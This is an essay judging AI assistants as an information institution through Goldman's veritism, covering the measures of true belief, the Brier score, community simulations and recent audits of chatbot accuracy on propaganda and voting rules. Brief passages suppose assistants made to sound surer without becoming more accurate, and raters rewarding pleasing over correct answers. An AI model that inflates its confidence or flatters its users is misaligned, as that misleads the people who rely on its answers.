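# Do AI assistants spread true beliefs? Judging them as an information institution

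## Grading an information source by the true beliefs it produces

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants, and so are the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as primary tools for finding things out that rival search engines on questions that call for synthesis. People now ask them questions they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia or asked a friend. Whether that change is for the better depends partly on whether people end up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Philosophers had worked out how to ask this about courts, newspapers and encyclopedias well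 before AI assistants existed.

People take much of what they believe from others. As the philosopher C. A. J. Coady pointed out, few have examined the circulation of the blood or checked the geography of the world for themselves, so they rely on somebody else's word. Yet epistemology, the study of knowledge, long treated the pursuit of truth as work for one person thinking alone. René Descartes wanted to build only on his own reasoning. John Locke denied that other men's opinions "floating in one's brain" amount to knowledge, and the Royal Society of London took the motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take no one's word for it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* uses these examples to show how individualist the tradition was.

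Social epistemology starts from this dependence. Some of its practitioners ask when a person may believe what another says, some ask what it is for a group, such as a jury, to know something, and others study institutions. An earlier version of the same entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001), illustrates the study of institutions with the question of how often a trial procedure reaches the right verdict and how a different procedure would do. *Systems-oriented social epistemology* (Goldman, 2010) extends the method to digital media and compares traditional journalism with blogs. AI assistants are a natural next case for this method.

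### Truth rather than agreement

Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, gave this work its best-known standard. In *Foundations of social epistemics*, Goldman (1987) proposed appraising social procedures by their tendency to foster true belief. He rejected three other ways of appraising how a society forms its opinions: relativism, consensualism (agreement is the goal) and expertism (the experts' view is the measure). His book *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) developed the idea at length, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* credits the book with the idea's lasting name, veritism.

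Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, treats belief as a matter of degree. Someone whose confidence in a claim rises from 40 to 80 percent after reading an article has gained if the claim is true and lost if it is false. A practice is intellectually good if, on average, it moves its users towards the truth. Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, ranks believing the truth as best, suspending judgment as next best and believing a falsehood as worst. He calls the value of a person's state of belief on a question its veritistic value, which rises with confidence in the true answer. A source that misleads people can therefore leave them worse off than no source at all.

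Goldman rejects agreement as the goal because a community that agrees the earth is flat has achieved nothing intellectually, though he grants that agreement is valuable for keeping the peace. He holds that a claim is normally true or false whatever anyone believes. The sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar had denied this. After studying a laboratory of neuroendocrinologists, they concluded that a scientific fact comes into being when scientists stop contesting a statement. Goldman replies that the debate in the laboratory may well explain why the scientists ended up agreeing, but this leaves open whether something outside the debate caused the traces on their instruments. In his 2009 article, he supposes that 273 biochemists accept the existence of a certain bacillus and 271 doubt it. If belief made the fact, the bacillus would exist because most of them accepted it, and the answer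 would reverse if five more doubters, who had been presumed dead, turned up alive.

A softer objection is that many facts, such as what day it is or whether a killing was manslaughter, really are human creations. Goldman grants that people invent the categories but denies that anything follows about truth within them. Once the criteria for manslaughter exist, whether an act meets them is a matter of fact. This reply matters for assistants because many everyday questions are about laws, schedules, prices and rules, and these questions have right answers too.

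Goldman writes that the intellectual value of true belief is one kind of value among several, and that other kinds can probably trump it. Veritism covers only this kind, which people can assess with some care before they argue about the rest.

### How an assistant produces an answer, and why it counts as an institution

Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* how developers first train the underlying model on a massive dataset of text from the web. The model learns to predict how a text continues, and its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, come to store a vast amount of information about the world that questions can draw out. Further training teaches the model to answer. People write example answers for it to imitate, and raters compare or score its answers; the developers then adjust the model to make high-scoring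 kinds of answer more likely. For some subjects, other AI models now do part of the scoring, using written criteria. Finally, many assistants can search the web while composing a reply and use what they find. Errors can enter at each stage. The original text may be wrong, a rater may prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, or the search may turn up a bad page. Given Goldman's argument, the ratings are a particular concern, because they record what a rater approved of, which is closer to consensus than to truth.

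Philosophers disagree about whether an AI assistant can give testimony. Some hold that testimony needs a speaker who bears responsibility for what he says, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, while others would extend the concept to machines. A veritist doesn't need to settle this dispute. Goldman defines a social practice as any sequence of events that involves two or more agents and helps produce beliefs. The use of an assistant fits this definition even if the software is not an agent, because the people who wrote the training text, the raters, the company's staff and the user are all agents. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that what matters for ethics and safety is how these systems affect people, whether or not the systems can hold justified beliefs.

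An assistant can be compared to an institution because it runs on rules, and the same rules reach everyone who uses it. A company decides how to train the model, when it should search and when it should decline to answer, and each decision changes what a very large number of people read. These rules can be better or worse, and people can change them. Goldman's model case is the forensic laboratory. In many jurisdictions a single laboratory reports on all the evidence from crime scenes, and its staff know that prosecutors like to hear of a match. The economist Roger Koppl predicted that competition would reduce false reports, and he and his colleagues tested this in a gaming experiment that mimicked the situation. With three senders of reports instead of one, the error rate fell by two-thirds, without anyone having to become more honest by nature. A gaming experiment differs from a working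 laboratory, but this one shows the sort of improvement a veritist looks for.

### Five standards

"Fosters true belief" is too coarse a test on its own, because a source can do well by it in several ways that pull apart. The philosopher Paul Thagard took five standards from Goldman's earlier books and set them out in an appraisal of the internet's value to scientists. Thagard (1997), in *Internet Epistemology*, defines them in roughly these terms:

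- Reliability is the share of true beliefs among all the beliefs that a source produces.
- Power is how many of the questions that interest people the source helps them answer truly.
- Speed is how quickly it leads people to true answers.
- Fecundity is how many people gain true beliefs from it.
- Efficiency is how well it limits the cost of getting true answers.

Reliability and power are the two standards most easily confused. Suppose people have a hundred questions and believe whatever answers they get. One source answers sixty of the questions and gets 57 right, so its reliability is 95 percent (57 of 60) and its power is 57 percent (57 of 100). A second source answers all hundred and gets 80 right, so both figures are 80 percent. The second source leaves people with 23 more true beliefs than the first, but also 17 more false ones. Neither standard settles which source is better, because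 that depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to be ignorant.

Real institutions face the same choice. Goldman discusses British libel law, which required a newspaper to prove its allegations when somebody sued. The European edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Saudi Arabia was monitoring certain bank accounts for links to terrorism, which the paper could hardly prove in open court because the Saudi government was secretive. Britain's highest court sided with the paper in 2006 because it found that the story served the public interest. The old rule presumably existed to keep false and defamatory stories out of print, but it kept out true ones as well, and Goldman thinks the change will arguably do more good than harm. In terms of the five standards, the old rule increased reliability but reduced power, and an assistant that declines to answer whenever it is in doubt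 does the same.

### The printing press, the web and Wikipedia

Thagard applies the standards to the printing press before the web. The press did well on fecundity, with the number of books rising from 30,000 before Gutenberg to nine million by 1500, and on speed and efficiency, since scholars no longer had to travel to a rare copy or pay for months of a scribe's labour. It also added power by letting the astronomer Tycho Brahe compare old records and spot anomalies in them. The gain in reliability is less clear. Hand-copying introduced new mistakes with every copy, whereas a press introduced none once the type was set, and a printer could send out a list of errata afterwards. But printers also published nonsense such as horoscopes, which appeared in print shortly after Gutenberg's Bible and well before any astronomical observations.

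In one of Thagard's examples, moving a reference book to the web improved it by several standards at once. *Mendelian Inheritance in Man*, which covers human genetic traits and diseases, cost $165, sat mostly in research libraries and came out in a new edition about every two years. The online version, which opened in December 1995, changed almost daily, and anyone with an internet connection could search it. Thagard also points out that search engines increase power as well as saving time, because in a very large database they turn up answers that people would otherwise never have found.

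He discusses reliability last, as the standard that matters most for a critical look at the web. Web pages are easy to correct, and colleagues who read a draft by email can catch its mistakes. But nobody screens what people post. A profit-driven publisher applies at least some standard of credibility, whereas anyone could claim in a newsgroup that the U.S. Navy had shot down flight TWA 800, and people everywhere could read it. In his summary, the web combines less scrutiny with more access. This combination is the main worry, because wide access spreads errors as effectively as truths.

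Thagard's overall verdict is favourable, but his evidence for it is limited. He describes cases in which a careful scientist could learn something faster or more cheaply than before, and he did not count how many true or false beliefs resulted. He also says that he meant to describe the internet at its best. Nearly thirty years later, Thagard (2026) applies the same question about reliability to new AI models in *AI Boom or Doom?*, asking how well they establish knowledge "rather than promulgating falsehoods".

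Wikipedia was a harder test of the method because the standards seemed to conflict there. Anyone can edit it, experts get little deference, and contributors may be anonymous. Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, takes these worries seriously and reviews the evidence on its accuracy. Some researchers had planted plausible errors to see how long they would last. Editors usually repaired vandalism within minutes, although a false claim that tied the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stood for over four months. When the journal *Nature* had experts compare science entries without knowing which encyclopedia they came from, Wikipedia came out only slightly less reliable than *Britannica*, which called the study "fatally flawed" in a published reply. The results in philosophy were more mixed, with P. D. Magnus finding more major errors in Wikipedia and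 more minor ones in *Britannica*. A study of medical entries found no inaccuracies but several significant omissions.

Fallis weighs this small deficit against the other standards. Wikipedia was several times larger than *Britannica*, which counts toward its power. Contributors could publish new material without waiting for an editor, which counts toward its speed, and anyone online could read it for free, which counts toward its fecundity. He concludes that these virtues arguably outweigh any shortfall in reliability, but allows that the balance depends on the reader's purpose, since an error matters much more to somebody choosing a medical treatment than to somebody reading out of curiosity.

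The conclusion seems right, but some parts of it are better supported than others. Researchers had tested Wikipedia's reliability, whereas Fallis infers its power, speed and fecundity from its size and design. Size is only a rough measure of power, because an encyclopedia can add a million entries on subjects that hardly anyone asks about. The reliability figures also depend on experts to identify errors, so they can be only as accurate as the experts' judgments. Veritism permits this reliance on experts. Fallis, citing Goldman, accepts that consensus can often be "diagnostic of truth", so expert agreement may be evidence that a statement is true without making it true.

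### What the words measure

Thagard and Fallis use "reliability" in slightly different senses. Thagard means the ratio of true beliefs to all the beliefs that a practice fosters. Fallis, for most of his paper, calls a source reliable if most of the information it contains is accurate. The share of true beliefs people form from a source can be higher or lower than the share of its information that is accurate.

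If a source makes a hundred statements and ten are false, readers who reject those ten and believe the rest form only true beliefs. Readers who believe the ten and doubt half of the others form 45 true beliefs and ten false ones, so about 82 percent of their beliefs are true. Fallis notes near the end of his paper that an entry can contain only accurate sentences and still mislead by what it leaves out. Such an entry could score perfectly on its statements and poorly on the beliefs it produces. The problems the medical study found were omissions. Testers can grade statements easily by asking a list of questions and marking the answers. To learn about beliefs, they have to study readers, including how far those readers trust the source and whether they check it.

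"Fecundity" in this scheme means reach. Thagard glosses it as truths for many people, and Fallis as how many people can acquire the knowledge. A source that a billion people consult about train times could thus be enormously fecund even if nobody discovered anything through it. Philosophers of science often use the word differently, calling a theory fecund, or fruitful, when it leads to further discoveries. Here discoveries go under power, which is where Thagard puts Darwin, who arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus on population, and the three physicists who wrote a paper together within days of an email about black holes.

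### Compared with what?

Fallis, following Goldman, holds that we should usually judge an institution relative to alternatives, which leaves open which alternatives to use. A reliability of 80 percent is poor compared with an expert's but very good compared with a rumour's. Most people who argued about Wikipedia compared it with *Britannica*. Fallis takes from Bertrand Meyer the suggestion that this was the wrong comparison. Without Wikipedia, its readers would have read whatever free websites their search engine returned, rather than going to a library to consult an encyclopedia. To find out whether the world is better off with Wikipedia, one has to compare it with those websites.

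The rule changes the verdict considerably. A source slightly worse than *Britannica* may be far better than a random web page, and Fallis thinks that Wikipedia "presumably" was. He cites comparisons of Wikipedia with traditional encyclopedias, and separate studies that found significant amounts of inaccurate information on the web, including one on advice for managing fever in children. He cites no study that compared Wikipedia with ordinary websites on the same questions. His inference is reasonable, particularly since far fewer people check an ordinary website, but nobody had measured the difference his argument depends on.

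The comparator, the source that people would use if the one under judgment did not exist, is harder to identify for AI assistants because people ask them so many kinds of question. Suppose an assistant is right 85 percent of the time about some family of medical questions. Whether it improves a user's beliefs depends on what the user would have done without it. Someone who would have trusted web pages that are right 75 percent of the time gains by switching, while someone who would have called a doctor who is right 95 percent of the time loses. A third user, who would have asked nobody, acquires many true beliefs and some false ones. Goldman ranks false belief below ignorance, so she is better off on some questions and worse off on others.

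An assistant can also be compared with assistants that do not exist yet. Goldman asks which of several possible practices would be best, and adds that perhaps only one of them actually exists. Someone deciding whether to consult an assistant should compare it with the other sources available to them. A company or regulator deciding how assistants ought to work should compare today's product with the ones that different rules would bring about. An assistant can easily be better than the other available sources and still be worse than what different rules would produce. Comparing assistants with other sources is also becoming difficult. Fallis could use ordinary search results as the alternative, but those results now often begin with an answer that an AI model wrote.

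## Measuring a gain in true belief

To compare an assistant with the web pages or the doctor that someone would otherwise have consulted, we need to measure how much each source improves her beliefs. Goldman's framework allows two ways to do this. The first treats belief as all or nothing and puts numbers on his ranking, so that on a yes/no question true belief scores 1, suspended judgment 0.5 and false belief 0. The second sets a person's veritistic value on a question equal to her confidence in the true answer, from 0 to 1. If Mary is 80 percent sure that it will rain tomorrow, she scores 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it stays dry. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson 2011) mentions the first scale but uses the second, which Goldman finds clearer.

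On this scale, Goldman's reader who moves from 0.40 to 0.80 gains 0.40 if the claim is true. If it is false, she loses 0.40, because her confidence in the true answer, that the claim is false, drops from 0.60 to 0.20. Both scales weight errors and successes equally, so someone who fears error more than ignorance would want a different scale.

### From one person to a public

An institution affects many people at once, so Goldman averages their confidence in the truth. In his illustration, four people start with confidence of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.20 in something true, a mean of 0.55. After they apply some practice, their confidence is 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80, a mean of 0.75. The practice has raised the mean by 0.20, although the third person's confidence fell. Since the result on one occasion may be a fluke, Goldman then averages the gains over many occasions, with different groups and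 different starting beliefs.

For an assistant with N users, the calculation looks like this:

gain = (1/N) × the sum, over users i and questions q, of w(i,q) × [c_after(i,q) − c_before(i,q)]

Here c(i,q) is user i's confidence in the true answer to question q, and w(i,q) is the weight of that question for that user, with each user's weights adding up to 1. Goldman counts a question only if it interests the person. *Epistemic Value Theory and Social Epistemology* argues that he should also have weighted each true belief by how much the question interests us. If every question counted equally, an assistant could make up for its mistakes about medicines by being right about football scores.

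A mean also doesn't show who holds the true beliefs. Angere and Olsson (2017), in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, compare it with a country's GDP per head, which doesn't show how wealth is distributed. Four people with confidence of 0.75 in the truth have the same mean as three who are certain of the truth and one who is certain of a falsehood. The mean can even rise while the group's majority vote switches from the true answer to the false one. This happens if four people at 0.55 become three at 0.45 and one at 1, which raises the mean to about 0.59.

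### Why a listener can expect to gain

Goldman wanted to show that at least one practice raises veritistic value on average. He and the mathematician Moshe Shaked proved this for updating by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising confidence in the light of evidence. The rule multiplies a person's confidence in each answer by the likelihood of the evidence if that answer were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In Goldman's example, a medical test, the two likelihoods are the chance of a positive result in a patient who has the disease and in one who doesn't. *Results on inquiry and truth possession* (Goldman and Shaked 1991) showed that every experiment increases possession of the truth on average, given a certain assumption about how to measure it. The measure above, plain confidence in the true answer, meets this assumption. The theorem also requires that the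 person's likelihoods match the real ones, that she not already be certain, and that the evidence be likelier on one answer than on the other. What other people say is evidence too, so the theorem covers testimony, and it applies equally well to an assistant's reply.

The proof for a yes/no reply is short. Suppose that some hypothesis H is true and that a user starts with confidence p in it. The assistant replies "yes" with probability a if H is true and with probability b if H is false, and the user knows both figures. Before she reads the reply, she therefore gives the two possible replies these probabilities:

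D1 = pa + (1 − p)b for "yes"

D2 = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b) for "no"

D1 and D2 add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in H becomes pa/D1 after a "yes" and p(1 − a)/D2 after a "no". Since H is in fact true, she gets a "yes" with probability a and a "no" with probability 1 − a. Weighting the two outcomes accordingly gives

expected confidence in H = p[a²/D1 + (1 − a)²/D2]

She gains on average if the bracket is greater than 1. Putting 1 − D1 in place of D2 and rearranging shows that

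a²/D1 + (1 − a)²/D2 = 1 + (a − D1)²/(D1 × D2)

A square is never negative, so the bracket is at least 1 and her expected confidence is at least p. The difference a − D1 equals (1 − p)(a − b), which is zero only if she was already certain of H or the assistant is equally likely to say "yes" whether H is true or false. If H is false, the same argument with the labels swapped shows that her confidence that H is false rises on average.

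Suppose a user starts with 0.5 confidence in the true answer, and the assistant is right 90 percent of the time whichever answer is true. Nine times in ten she reads the right answer and her confidence in the truth rises to 0.9. One time in ten she reads the wrong answer and it drops to 0.1. Her expected confidence in the truth is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The theorem guarantees a gain only on average, and a user who reads the wrong answer is much worse off than before she asked.

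### Overtrust and the choice of measure

Now suppose she treats the same assistant as if it were right 99 percent of the time. Her confidence in the truth ends at 0.99 when the assistant is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, so on average it is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. By Goldman's measure, she has done better than the user who trusted the assistant exactly as much as it deserved. If she believed it completely, she would do better still, at 0.9.

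This is because the measure is linear, so each extra point of confidence in the truth counts the same wherever she starts. A little more trust helps her nine times for every time it hurts her, and the gain and the loss are the same size. A company could exploit this by making its assistant sound surer of itself without correcting any answers. If users moved from calibrated trust to 99 percent, their veritistic value would rise by as much as if the company had improved the assistant's accuracy from 90 to about 94 percent and kept their trust calibrated.

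The Brier score does not have this defect. It is the average, over many yes/no questions, of the squared difference between 1 and a person's confidence in the true answer, so lower is better. Squaring makes a large error count much more than several small ones. The calibrated user scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.090, while the overtrusting user scores 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99², or about 0.098.

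| How often the source is right | How often the user thinks it is right | Expected confidence in the truth (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source consulted | n/a | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | 0.090 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.892 | 0.098 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.420 | 0.490 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.520 | 0.240 |

The fifth row shows the effect of trusting an inaccurate source too much. A source can be right only 40 percent of the time on some family of yes/no questions, for instance where a misconception is popular. Someone who treats it as 90 percent reliable ends with an expected confidence in the truth of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, which is worse than the 0.5 she started with. Her Brier score nearly doubles. If she knew the source's real accuracy, she would lean slightly against its answers and gain a little, even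 though it is right less often than a coin flip.

For a user who starts at 0.5, two formulas cover all these cases. If the source is right with probability r and she treats it as right with probability t, her expected confidence in the truth is (1 − r) + t(2r − 1), which rises with t for any source better than chance. Her expected Brier score is r(1 − r) + (t − r)², where the first term is the unavoidable error from using an imperfect source and the second is the error added by misjudging its reliability, which is zero only when t equals r.

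The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had the same idea in 1926. He wrote that if a man is always going to think the same way about yellow toadstools, his confidence that one is unwholesome should equal the proportion that are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports that Williams and Pettigrew turned this remark into a test for measures of accuracy. If someone has the same confidence in each of three propositions, two of which are true, the measure should rate a confidence of two thirds as the most accurate. The Brier score passes this test, but a linear score rates certainty in all three as best. Together with two technical conditions, the test picks out the strictly proper measures, under which a person always expects her actual confidence to score best.

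The Brier score also has a practical justification, which the same entry traces to Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein. They judge a person's confidence by how well she would do if she acted on it, averaged over the decisions she might face. Suppose somebody offers her a ticket that pays £1 if H is true, at a price drawn at random between £0 and £1, and she buys whenever the price is below her confidence. If H is true and her confidence is x, she misses an average profit of (1 − x)²/2 by refusing good offers. If H is false, she loses an average of x²/2 by accepting bad ones. In both cases the cost is half her Brier score. The overtrusting user buys tickets that a calibrated user would turn down, and over many purchases she loses money on them.

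In the linear measure's defense, the difference between 0.090 and 0.098 is tiny, and a user who only has to pick "yes" or "no" would choose the same answer at 90 percent as at 99. But many choices depend on how much doubt remains. A one-in-ten chance of error is a good reason to check a dose with a pharmacist, while a one-in-a-hundred chance may not seem like one. The linear measure is easy to read and good enough for comparing sources whose users trust them about as much as they deserve. The Brier score is safer when trust itself may change, as when a company redesigns an assistant's tone.

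### Fallis's criticism of the theorem

Fallis (2002), in *Goldman on Probabilistic Inference*, argues that the theorem is much less significant than Goldman supposed. One objection is that accurately estimating how reliable one's evidence is is harder than it sounds. Goldman concedes that matching the real likelihoods isn't easy, but replies that a practice can be worth identifying even if few people manage to carry it out. The difficulty is serious for users of assistants, who need to know how reliable the assistant is on the kind of question they are asking. An assistant that is right 90 percent of the time overall might be right 99 percent of the time about capital cities and 60 percent about local parking rules, and write equally fluently about both.

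Fallis also objects that being objectively likely to end up closer to the truth, in the theorem's sense, is less valuable than it sounds. "Objectively" here means that the gain holds whichever answer is true, not just by the person's own estimate. Fallis and Liddell (2002), in *Further results on inquiry and truth possession*, argue that every scientifically acceptable measure must be proper. They also show that no proper measure with a limited range of scores, such as the Brier score, meets the theorem's condition. On many acceptable measures, then, evidence is expected to help only by the person's own estimate.

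Suppose, for example, that H is true, that the user is already 90 percent sure of it, and that she correctly takes the assistant to be 90 percent reliable. Before she asks, her Brier score is 0.1², or 0.01. If the assistant confirms H, her confidence rises to about 0.99 and her score improves slightly. If it denies H, as it does one time in ten, her confidence falls to 0.5 and her score rises to 0.25. Her expected score after asking is about 0.025, two and a half times worse than before, although she made no mistake in reasoning. Her expected score on the linear measure still improves, from 0.90 to about 0.94.

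She can't know that she is in this situation. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that H is false, in which case asking would improve her expected score from 0.81 to about 0.32. Weighting both possibilities by their probabilities, she expects asking to improve her score from 0.09 to about 0.055. Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, proves more generally that if a measure of epistemic value meets a requirement of stability, a person never expects free learning to leave her worse off. The objective guarantee also holds for one proper measure, the logarithm of one's confidence in the truth, but this measure has no lower limit and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who was certain and wrong.

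So a weaker form of the theorem holds for the Brier score. If people are right on nine in ten of the questions where they are 90 percent sure, and they judge the assistant's reliability correctly, consulting it improves their beliefs on average. But the Brier score improves only for the people who were wrong, and gets slightly worse for those who were right.

### Simulated communities

Anyone who wants to calculate veritistic value seems to need the true answers already. Goldman thought a clear definition was worth having anyway, just as an employer should specify what a job requires even if good candidates are hard to spot. Olsson objects that writing down the qualifications is a waste of time if nobody can tell whether a candidate has them. He answers the original problem by arguing that many practices have the same value whichever answer is true. For example, a good weather forecaster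 is as likely to be right about a wet day as about a dry one. A forecaster who always predicts rain is right only on wet days, so his grade depends on how often it rains. Similarly, the grade of an assistant that tended to agree with whatever a question suggested would depend on how often users' suggestions are true. On Olsson's approach, we don't need to know the answer to each question people ask, but somebody still has to measure the source's reliability on questions with known answers.

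A second worry is that practices have to be judged across countless situations that have never arisen. Olsson answers it with Laputa, a computer program he built with Staffan Angere that simulates groups of people trying to settle the same yes/no question. Each simulated person has a starting belief, makes her own inquiries with a certain accuracy, and passes on a "yes" or "no" to those she is linked to once her confidence crosses a threshold. Everyone uses Bayes' rule to update both her belief and her trust in each source. She trusts a sender more after a message she expected and less after a surprising one. The program generates thousands of random groups that follow a given practice and calculates the average gain in confidence in the truth.

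In one test, Olsson compared groups of truth-tellers, who assert claims they are more than 90 percent sure of, with groups of liars, who assert claims they think have less than a 10 percent chance of being true. The truth-tellers gained 0.292 out of a possible 0.5, and the liars gained 0.098. Lying still produced a gain because listeners learned to believe the opposite of what liars told them, as with the 40 percent source in the table.

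Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, report the less expected result that simulated people did better if they overrated their own inquiries. When those inquiries were right 60 percent of the time, raising people's trust in them from 60 to 70 percent increased the gain by 70 percent. When they were right 80 percent of the time, raising trust from 80 to 90 percent increased it by only 9 percent. Vallinder and Olsson explain that an unlucky run of wrong results can persuade a person that her inquiries are worse than chance, so that she then takes even correct results as evidence for the opposite, and that overconfidence protects her from this. They call their evidence for this explanation inconclusive. The measure may also be partly responsible, because linear veritistic value rewards overtrust even in a single exchange. Rerunning the simulation with the Brier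 score would help to separate the two effects.

In Vallinder and Olsson's model, overrating other people rarely helped. The best level of trust in others was between 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 means ignoring what they say. Other people's reports reflected their random starting beliefs as well as what they had found out. When everybody started out leaning towards the truth, high trust in others did no harm.

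Angere and Olsson ran 25,000 simulations of groups of up to 25 people and found that groups whose members never communicated gained about five times as much true belief as groups in which everyone could talk to everyone. If most members started out wrong, their repeated messages outweighed what individuals found out themselves, and some came to distrust their own correct results. The harm came from repetition, because more communication never reduced the gain when people could pass on an answer only after a new inquiry of their own supported it.

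These figures come from a program that makes strong assumptions, one of which is that listeners treat their sources as independent even after those sources have talked to one another. Olsson warns that small design decisions or programming errors could affect the results. The simulations are most useful for showing that a practice can have surprising effects and for identifying the assumption responsible. They vary how densely people are linked, but don't show what happens when everyone consults the same source.

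### A model, a product, or a product in use

To calculate any of these values for an assistant, one has to decide what the practice is. Goldman defines a practice very broadly, and Olsson defines it as a constraint on the state of a network, which allows almost anything. This is an old problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Adler (2005) notes that critics have faulted reliabilism for lacking a principled way to say which process that is. When someone asks an assistant about a drug and believes the answer, what they did can be described as asking an assistant, as asking this particular assistant, and also as asking this assistant about drugs with web search turned off. Each description may have a different success rate.

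An evaluation of an AI assistant can grade at least three things. The first is the underlying model, tested on a fixed list of questions. The second is the product, which adds web search, the company's instructions and its rules on when to decline, so the same model can give different answers in two products. The third is the product as a particular public uses it, including the questions those people ask, the beliefs they start with and how much they trust the answers.

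Only the third has a veritistic value in Goldman's sense. Suppose again that an assistant is right 90 percent of the time and its users know this. A user with no opinion gains 0.32 on the linear measure. A user who was already 95 percent sure of the truth gains about 0.01, while one who believed a common misconception and gave the truth only a 10 percent chance gains about 0.35. A user who reads the answer and ignores it gains nothing. The model's test score would be 90 percent in all four cases.

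The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two training methods can reasonably compare models on the same questions, because the same public will use either model. A company deciding whether its assistant should search the web has to compare products. Whether assistants leave a country better informed is a question about products in use. The answer could change with the same software if people began asking about different things or checking more of what they read.

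Goldman adds that even when a practice has a track record, it is an uncertain guide because it may partly reflect accidents that won't recur. He wants to judge the practice by its propensity, meaning how it would perform across a range of possible uses. This is especially hard for assistants because companies keep replacing the models inside them. A product may have changed by the time researchers have measured its effect on users' beliefs.

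## Reliability: how often what assistants say is true

In audits published between October 2025 and October 2026, the share of bad answers from AI assistants ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Much of this variation comes from which questions the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure. Thagard defines reliability as the share of beliefs that are true, but the audits grade answers, so the figures below don't show what readers came to believe.

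### Questions about false stories

One way to test an assistant is to ask it about something that never happened. NPR, the American public radio network, did this with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, and reported the results in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one (why did this happen?). They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in mid-July 2026. All six chatbots could search the web.

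An answer counted as a debunking only if it began by giving the right answer or challenging the premise, analysed the claim accurately, and reached the correct conclusion. The six chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time on average. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the mistake.

Thirty questions is a small sample. A chatbot that would debunk 75 percent of such stories in the long run could by chance score anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent on 30 of them, and the range is probably wider here because the questions come in pairs about the same story. The test is therefore better for estimating a rough average than for ranking the six products.

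The average looks better than NewsGuard's result from a year earlier, but the two tests used different stories and scoring, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots improved. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that in August 2025 chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time, partly because they had stopped declining to answer. Reliability also varies by product. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53 percent of the time.

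Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has run a longer test. Since February 2026, its reporters have asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their own article. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all mistook a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window for a real one. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

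Of the 39 errors, 33 came before the fact check appeared, and 27 of those concerned pictures or videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. These are still errors, because a model that can't see a picture should say so. But they may be weak evidence of how well the same model would judge a picture that a user uploads.

### Questions about voting

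The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several audits of how assistants answer ordinary questions about voting rules. These rules differ by state and often by county, and they change between elections, but each question has an official answer.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation, gives the most detailed account of its method. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested the default free models of six developers in June 2026, with web search on. With advice from election officials, they wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states, then compared the answers with official sources. In English, 71 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were plainly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent accurate and complete,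 followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84 percent. The other four scored between 61 and 66 percent. Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong election date in two answers.

In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 to 55 percent. ISD chose states with recent rule changes or pending lawsuits, and warns against treating the results as typical of the country.

A second audit tried to match voters' own questions more closely. Researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good took prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven products, including Google's AI summaries. The questions covered the rules for voting and the candidates in 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics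 were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story on the audit.

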